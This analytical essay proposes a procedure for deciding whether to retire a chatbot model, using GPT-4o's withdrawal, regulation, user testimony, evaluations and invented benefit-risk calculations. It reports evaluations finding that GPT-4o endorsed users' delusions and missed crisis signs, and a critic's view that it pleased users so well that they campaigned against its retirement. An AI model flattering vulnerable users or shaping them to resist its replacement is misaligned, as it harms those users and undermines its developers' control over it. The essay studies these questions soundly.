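The FDA has little control over ChatGPT. Whether software counts as a medical device depends largely on what its maker intends it for, so a chatbot sold as a treatment for depression needs the agency's permission, while a general-purpose assistant that depressed people happen to use usually doesn't. On 6 November 2025, an FDA advisory committee met to discuss mental health devices based on generative AI, none of which the agency had yet authorized. Members considered a hypothetical chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with depression, then harder cases such as sales without a prescription and use by children. They discussed the evidence, labelling and monitoring such a product would need. The meeting produced no rules for companion chatbots.

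Illinois has banned AI therapy since August 2025. Therapists there may use AI for administrative tasks but not for diagnosis or treatment, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI plans to add new mental health safeguards for ChatGPT*. Since November 2025, New York has required companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thinking and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a human.

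California's law, in force since 1 January 2026, requires similar precautions, plus a reminder every three hours for users the company knows are minors. People harmed by a violation can sue. The law defines a companion chatbot partly by whether it can meet a user's social needs, not just by how the company advertises it, so it may well cover a general assistant that the FDA does not regulate.

In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Character.AI, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm and make money from engagement. The commission can compel answers but does not have to publish them in full.

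From July 2027, companies covered by the California law must also report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. A high number could mean that many users are in distress or that the company is good at noticing distress, and a company could lower the number by looking less carefully. Neither California nor New York requires a company to find out whether its users are better or worse off, or to explain why it withdraws a model.

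## How can testimony and studies be combined in one decision?

A developer would have no ready-made method for learning whether its users were better off and then explaining what it decided. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to monitor high-risk systems and the most powerful general-purpose models after release, but it doesn't specify how to analyse the results, as Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. The problem will recur with every popular model. When OpenAI set a retirement date for GPT-5.6 in November 2026, users called the change "painful" and said its replacement, GPT-6.2, was worse (Blake, 2026, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*).

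The procedure below combines ideas from drug regulation and from published proposals for tracking AI incidents. The combination is an untested suggestion.

1. Split the testimony into separate claims, and date each one.
2. Record who gathered the accounts, how they asked for them, and who is missing.
3. Write down what evidence could settle each claim.
4. Test the claims that could change the decision.
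5. Decide separately for groups of users whom the model affects differently.
6. Publish the reasons, and the findings that would reverse the decision.

Suppose a user posts that GPT-4o calmed their panic attacks last November, that GPT-5 is useless for autistic people, and that OpenAI promised plenty of notice. Each claim needs different evidence, so a company that accepted or rejected the post as a whole could easily misjudge at least one of them.

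The second step applies to companies' evidence as much as to a campaign's survey. For example, OpenAI found that clinicians preferred GPT-5's replies to GPT-4o's. The record for that finding would include the facts that OpenAI chose the conversations and that nobody followed up with the users.

### How far should 1,300 accounts change a developer's mind?

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours one explanation over another. It is the chance of seeing the evidence if one explanation is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the other is true. Multiplying by it updates the odds:

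odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose 100,000 people use a model, and a campaign collects 1,300 very positive accounts. An optimist at the company thinks the model helps 30% of users and harms 1%, while a pessimist thinks it helps 5% and harms 10%.

If the optimist is right, the model helped 30,000 people and about one in 23 of them wrote in. If the pessimist is right, it helped 5,000 and about one in four wrote in. That rate would be remarkable for an ordinary survey, but it is plausible here because these people are afraid of losing something they love and are urging one another to write. Some of the people the model is harming may also praise it. So suppose the chance of collecting at least 1,300 accounts is 90% if the optimist is right and 75% if the pessimist is. The likelihood ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.75 = 1.2. A manager who started with even odds should now put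 the chance that the optimist is right at only about 55%.

The same accounts are much better evidence for a smaller claim, such as that at least 1,000 users feel greatly helped, rather than fewer than 100. If at least 1,000 do, the campaign might have a 50% chance of collecting 1,300 accounts. If fewer than 100 do, more than 1,200 of the accounts would have to be fake or wildly exaggerated, and the chance of that might be 0.1%. The likelihood ratio is 500, so even a sceptic who initially gave the smaller claim a 10% probability should raise it to about 98%.

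These probabilities are all guesses, but no reasonable guesses would close the gap between 1.2 and 500. The accounts firmly establish that some people feel greatly helped, but they provide almost no evidence about whether the model does more good than harm.

Another 1,300 accounts wouldn't change that. Multiplying likelihood ratios is valid only when the pieces of evidence are independent, and accounts from people who answer the same appeal after reading each other's posts are not. The company would learn more by asking 1,000 users chosen at random. The optimist expects about 300 of them to report help and 10 to report harm, while the pessimist expects 50 and 100. Some users will misjudge what the model did to them, but the answers would probably still contradict one of the two predictions.

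### A cluster of similar, unusual harms

Now suppose that 12 strangers contact the company. Each says that the model told them, during the same fortnight, that they had been chosen to decode a message hidden in the prime numbers, and each attaches a transcript. If a recent update gave the model a tendency to write such things, the chance of the company receiving a cluster like this might be 20%. If the replies were unrelated glitches, the chance might be one in 10,000, so the likelihood ratio is 2,000.

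These 12 accounts are more informative than the 1,300 because they are detailed, alike and hard to explain in any other way. They would justify searching the logs the same day and perhaps undoing the update, but establishing that the model made anyone ill would take a comparison with similar people who got different replies. A cluster of unusual benefits deserves the same attention. If 12 strangers with a rare speech disorder described the same new way of using voice mode to hold a conversation, the company should try to learn why it works before changing voice mode.

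The accounts in the Human Line Project's files are somewhat like this cluster. Morrin and colleagues found that, of the 102 accounts that clearly described delusions, 47 involved a belief that the AI was conscious and 16 a belief in some scientific or pseudoscientific discovery. But members of a support group may have read each other's stories, and someone who becomes deluded while talking to a chatbot every night is quite likely to have delusions about the chatbot. So the similarity is weaker evidence than it would be among strangers.

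Testing the models is a more independent check. When *DelusionEval* gave models the conversation histories of affected users, GPT-4o scored 36.7 for endorsing delusions, compared with 18.5 for the older GPT-4 Turbo and 1.2 for GPT-5.4. So the support group was right that GPT-4o tended to go along with delusions, though these scores don't measure how that affected users.

### Harm and use have to be counted separately

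Two proposals would make such clusters easier to find. *Technological folie à deux* (2025) suggests a central platform where users, teachers and therapists could flag new cases, modelled on the UK's Yellow Card scheme for reporting drug side effects. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) suggests adapting the Yellow Card scheme itself, and notes that only regulators can make such monitoring compulsory. Current reporting laws mostly don't cover emotional harm. California's law on frontier AI, for example, covers only catastrophes, security breaches and loss of control, and applies to only a handful of companies.

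More reports would not show whether a product was becoming more dangerous or just more popular. Mengesha and colleagues therefore propose estimating harm and exposure separately, after first defining who is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts as harm, and the time period. In their main example, they ask how often chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, in US conversations where users sought support.

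| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking such support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations where the chatbot failed | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Failure rate | 60% | 33% |

On these estimates, failures rose by two-thirds even though each conversation became safer. A count of incidents would have been useless here. In one public database, the number of matching harms rose from two in 2024 to at least 10,014 in 2025, almost entirely because of two entries about broad estimates, one of them OpenAI's own statement about suicidal users.

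The estimates are rough. Mengesha and colleagues took the failure rates from OpenAI's tests on difficult conversations and applied them to ordinary conversations and to other companies' chatbots, so the true number of failures may be far lower. They also assumed that the same share of users raised the subject in both years. They rate their confidence as medium, and in their own model the chance that use rose while risk fell is only 59%. A developer could avoid most of these assumptions by searching its own logs.

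### A benefit-risk table for GPT-4o

Suppose OpenAI could make its January 2026 decision again with everything known by December. The table below adapts the grid that FDA reviewers fill in, with an added row for the effects of removal because people had already made GPT-4o part of their lives.

| | What the evidence supports | What is still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Need | Some people used GPT-4o to manage a disability, do their work or cope with loneliness | How many people had needs like these |
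| Alternatives | Newer models score as well on empathy and better on recognizing a crisis | Whether they do the same job for the people who relied on GPT-4o |
| Benefit | Comfort on the day, and help with particular tasks | Whether users were better off months later than they would have been with another model |
| Risk | GPT-4o endorsed delusions and missed signs of crisis more often than newer models | How many people it made ill, and how many crises it prevented |
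| Safeguards | Routing, age checks and alerts to a trusted contact are all feasible | Whether they prevent harm or teach people to hide their distress |
| Removal | Many users were distressed in the following weeks | How many were still worse off six months later |

The middle column relies heavily on scripted and simulated conversations. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared models through the ChatGPT interface and found that GPT-5 reinforced delusions about a third as strongly as GPT-4o and escalated them about a sixth as strongly. Behaviour that looked similar in the first few turns could differ sharply later, so a short test would have missed much of the difference. GPT-4o's good behaviour still outweighed its bad behaviour in three of five conversations about mania and psychosis, but in none of the five about conspiracies.

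Newer models also have faults. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, GPT-4o averaged 9.68 out of 10 for avoiding harmful advice in a conversation about panic attacks, while GPT-5-mini averaged 7.64. Someone who used GPT-4o to get through panic attacks might therefore have had a good reason to prefer it, and a company that looked only at crisis scores would have missed that reason.

The main reason to decide by subgroup, rather than for users as a whole, is that kindness can help one person and harm another. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) describes 810 conversations between nine chatbots and simulated users with 30 profiles. The risk was highest where otherwise supportive replies reinforced the user's particular problem. For instance, reassurance may help a nervous student before an exam but make things worse for someone who seeks it compulsively.

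### Four options

Keeping GPT-4o unchanged would have protected everyone who depended on it, but it would also have left people prone to delusions with a model much more likely than its successors to agree with them. The FDA tolerates less risk when safer treatments exist. By that standard, anyone arguing to keep the model unchanged would need evidence that the newer models couldn't provide the same benefits, or that the differences in tests didn't matter in real life.

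OpenAI could instead have kept the model for informed adults with safeguards, much as the FDA brought alosetron back under restrictions. Adults who already relied on GPT-4o could have continued after reading a plain summary of its test results, and renewed their consent every three months. Consent wouldn't protect someone who was losing touch with reality, so some safeguards would have to work without the user's cooperation. OpenAI says its existing safety summaries, which carry warnings from one conversation to the next, cover only self-harm and harm to others. They therefore wouldn't catch a man in a manic episode who was planning to spend his savings. Reassuring controls can also backfire. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) describes a "control paradox", in which people who get more control over their data may reveal more and end up at greater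 risk.

Retirement with long notice and support might mean six months' warning, side-by-side sessions with newer models, and help moving saved instructions and projects. OpenAI gave ChatGPT's ordinary subscribers 15 days. It could evidently have given them longer, because it let business and education customers use GPT-4o inside custom versions of ChatGPT for another seven weeks, according to *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. OpenAI now promises developers who use its API at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires less, although it gave them only three months for GPT-4o and didn't explain why.

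Retiring a model immediately makes sense when keeping it for a few more months would lead to many more severe cases and no safeguard would work in time. OpenAI withdrew the April 2025 update to GPT-4o within days, but nobody lost the model because OpenAI could restore the previous version. OpenAI later planned to keep selling GPT-4o to developers for 11 months after removing it from ChatGPT, which is hard to reconcile with an emergency.

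Campaigners would add a fifth option, releasing the weights. According to 量子位, the coalition seeking this argues that OpenAI itself rated GPT-4o low risk for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomy. But those ratings don't cover delusions or dependence. Release is also the only option OpenAI could never reverse, because anyone could run the model without safeguards. A promise to store the weights would keep every other option open at little cost.

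### Which unknown facts would change the choice?

A rough calculation can identify the facts worth studying, even if all its numbers are invented. Suppose GPT-4o has 100,000 regular users, and 2,000 of them rely on it for help no other model gives them. Count each year of that help as one point per person. Suppose it also causes 30 more severe crises a year than a newer model would, after subtracting any it prevents, and count each crisis as a loss of 100 points.

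Safeguards prevent half of the extra crises, but they also shut out a fifth of the people who benefit and cause 200 points of upheaval. Sudden removal causes 1,000 points of upheaval, and three months' notice with support halves that. Over one year, the options score as follows:

- Keep unchanged: 2,000 − 3,000 = −1,000
- Keep for informed adults with safeguards: 1,600 − 1,500 − 200 = −100
- Retire after three months: 500 − 750 − 500 = −750
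- Retire at once: −1,000

A score of zero would mean that everyone moved to a newer model without trouble. Each row of the table after the first repeats the calculation with one assumption changed.

| Assumption | Keep unchanged | Keep with safeguards | Retire with notice | Retire at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | −1,000 | −100 | −750 | −1,000 |
| Safeguards prevent no crises | −1,000 | −1,600 | −750 | −1,000 |
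| 60 extra crises a year | −4,000 | −1,600 | −1,500 | −1,000 |
| 5 extra crises a year | 1,500 | 1,150 | −125 | −1,000 |

A different option ranks first in each row. The choice depends on how many crises the model causes and whether safeguards stop them, and nobody has measured either for GPT-4o. It also depends on whether users have a substitute. If a newer model could already meet the needs of 1,800 of the 2,000 people, both ways of keeping GPT-4o would rank below both ways of retiring it.

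Values can change the result just as easily. Counting a crisis as 200 points instead of 100 has the same effect as doubling the number of crises. Two staff members who disagree about GPT-4o may therefore agree on every fact, and finding that out before commissioning a study saves time. The FDA uses such calculations to inform its decisions but not to determine them. That is sensible here too, because the points make very rough guesses look exact.

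### A provisional decision, by subgroup

The decision is fairly easy for minors, who should have lost access to GPT-4o and been given support. The model did badly when an imaginary 17-year-old disclosed self-harm, newer models did better, and a teenager's willingness to take the risk doesn't make it acceptable. The same goes for adults who say they have had psychosis or mania, although OpenAI would rarely know about this history unless users disclosed it, and searching everyone's chats for signs of a diagnosis would be a serious intrusion.

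Adults who used GPT-4o for a particular task, such as turning speech into an ordered plan, have the strongest case for keeping it. OpenAI could have given them six more months with safeguards while it tested whether a newer model could do the task. Some people would exaggerate their needs to qualify. Requiring a doctor's letter would reduce that, but it would exclude people who can't afford a doctor. A company might do better to accept a user's own description and check a random sample.

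The case for continued access is weaker for adults who mainly wanted company. The comfort was real, but trials haven't found that a warm model improves average emotional health over a month, and these users may be the hardest to protect. It would have been reasonable to give them long notice and offer continued access if studies showed a lasting benefit. These judgements rest on incomplete evidence, and someone who expected safeguards to fail could reasonably choose to retire the model for everyone, with notice.

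OpenAI could have published a two-page decision listing the claims it accepted, rejected and couldn't settle, with an estimate of how many people each option would hurt. It would also state which results would change the decision. For example, OpenAI might promise to extend access if, after four months, disabled adults who lost GPT-4o were doing clearly worse than similar adults who kept it, and to end access early if the rate of severe crises among those who kept it passed a stated limit.

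Such a document should use the same baseline for all its comparisons. heise's *ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI compared its updated GPT-5 with GPT-4o in one result on suicide and self-harm, but with the previous GPT-5 in another.

### Studies that could settle the open questions

A survey of a random sample could measure how common the needs and harms are. If 10,000 regular users replied and 1% reported a serious harm, the margin of error would be about 0.2 percentage points, provided that the people who ignored the survey were similar to those who replied. Researchers who ask about suicide must respond when someone is in danger. People may lie if they fear losing the model by answering honestly, so an outside team should hold the answers and the company should see only totals.

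Researchers could contact former users one, six and twelve months after they leave, which could reveal harms and recoveries that a survey of current users would miss. But some people quit because using the model was taking over their lives, and an email about it could draw them back. When people sign up or leave, companies should ask for permission to contact them later. The follow-up messages should come from researchers and contain no link to the product.

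A staged retirement would measure the effects of losing the model. Suppose 6,000 adults agree to take part, and researchers randomly assign them to lose the model after two, four or six months. In the third month, 2,000 people will have lost it and 4,000 similar people will still have it. Two months later, researchers can see whether the people who lost it first have recovered. Researchers can't measure these effects by comparing subscribers with the business customers who kept the model seven weeks longer, because businesses differ from lonely subscribers in too many ways.

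People can't freely consent to a study if the company tells them to join or lose their companion tomorrow, so those who decline should get the same notice they would have had without a study. The researchers should also be able to remove anyone in crisis from the draw. It is too late to run such a study on GPT-4o in ChatGPT, but not on later models. A small study through the API may also remain possible after January, since OpenAI says that some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a model shuts down.

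Excluding vulnerable users makes a trial safer for its participants but much less informative, so the most valuable trials are also the hardest to justify. If 2% of vulnerable users have a severe crisis with one model and 1% with another, a trial with about 2,300 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In the general population, where the rates might be 0.02% and 0.01%, a trial would need about 235,000 people in each group to have the same chance.

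Researchers couldn't ethically assign someone with current psychosis to a model known to endorse delusions. They could first test newer models on simulated users, then run a trial comparing two that passed. The participants would be adults with depression or severe isolation who are under a clinician's care. An independent board should monitor the results and stop the trial if one group starts doing worse. The trial wouldn't measure GPT-4o's effect on the people at greatest risk, for whom logs and medical records will probably remain the best evidence.

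### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

Unlike a tablet, a chatbot responds differently depending on what each user writes, and the company can change the model at any time. For example, GPT-5's handling of emotional reliance improved greatly between versions dated 15 August and 3 October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*. The results of a six-month trial started in August, even if accurate, would have described a version that had since been replaced. Developers can partly address this by freezing a dated version for the length of a study and repeating the quick tests after each update.

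The ability to change a model also has advantages. A developer can sometimes fix a fault without withdrawing the model, whereas a drug company can't quickly remove a drug's side effect. The developer can also bring back an exact copy of a retired model years later if it kept the weights. Some retirements are therefore more reversible than they feel to users, which makes it easier for a developer to admit that it was wrong.

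The lack of a regulator is a more serious difference. The FDA can refuse a drug or demand another trial, but a developer that follows the six steps still judges its own product. Moore and colleagues recommend that companies commit to publishing their safety experiments whatever the results, but companies can break that commitment because no law enforces it.

### Delay, pressure and things that shouldn't be traded

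The procedure takes time, and while researchers recruit participants, a harmful model may go on hurting people, or users may go without a helpful one. This delay is a good reason to skip studies that couldn't change the decision and to take temporary precautions when a cluster of severe harms appears. It is a weaker reason to skip studies altogether, because much of the delay is avoidable. If OpenAI had begun surveying a random sample of users in GPT-4o's first month, it would have had more than a year of results before it first removed the model. For decisions that can't wait, a developer should set a deadline and state in advance what it will do if the evidence is still unclear.

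Weighing testimony may also reward whoever organizes best. If 10,000 letters can save a model, the next campaign will send 20,000, and people who are too ill or too busy to write will count for less. Companies can weaken the incentive to run larger campaigns by counting distinct claims rather than the number of people who make them. The thousandth account of being comforted would then add almost nothing, while a single account of a need nobody had mentioned may prompt an investigation. The same rule should apply to lawsuits, expert letters and a company's own collection of success stories.

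VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reports the view of a critic named Terre that the movement to save GPT-4o was evidence of the problem with the model, which had become so good at pleasing people that it had shaped them to resist its retirement. But people would also campaign to keep a product that was doing them a lot of good. If a campaign is about as likely in either case, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and a developer can infer almost nothing from the campaign about whether the model was manipulative or valuable.

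The most fundamental objection is that some interests shouldn't go into a sum at all. In the invented calculation, a severe crisis subtracts 100 points, so small gains in convenience for enough people could outweigh a child's suicide attempt. Many people would reasonably reject that conclusion whatever the numbers were. A developer can respect this objection by setting limits before comparing options. It might rule out any option that gives children a model known to miss signs of self-harm, that breaks a clear promise to give notice, or that misleads users about the risks.

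Such limits have to be few and specific. A rule that no option may contribute to a death would exclude all four options, since keeping GPT-4o might contribute to one person's suicide and removing it to another's. After applying the limits, the developer still has to choose between options that will each hurt somebody, and it owes those people an honest estimate of how many people each option will hurt.
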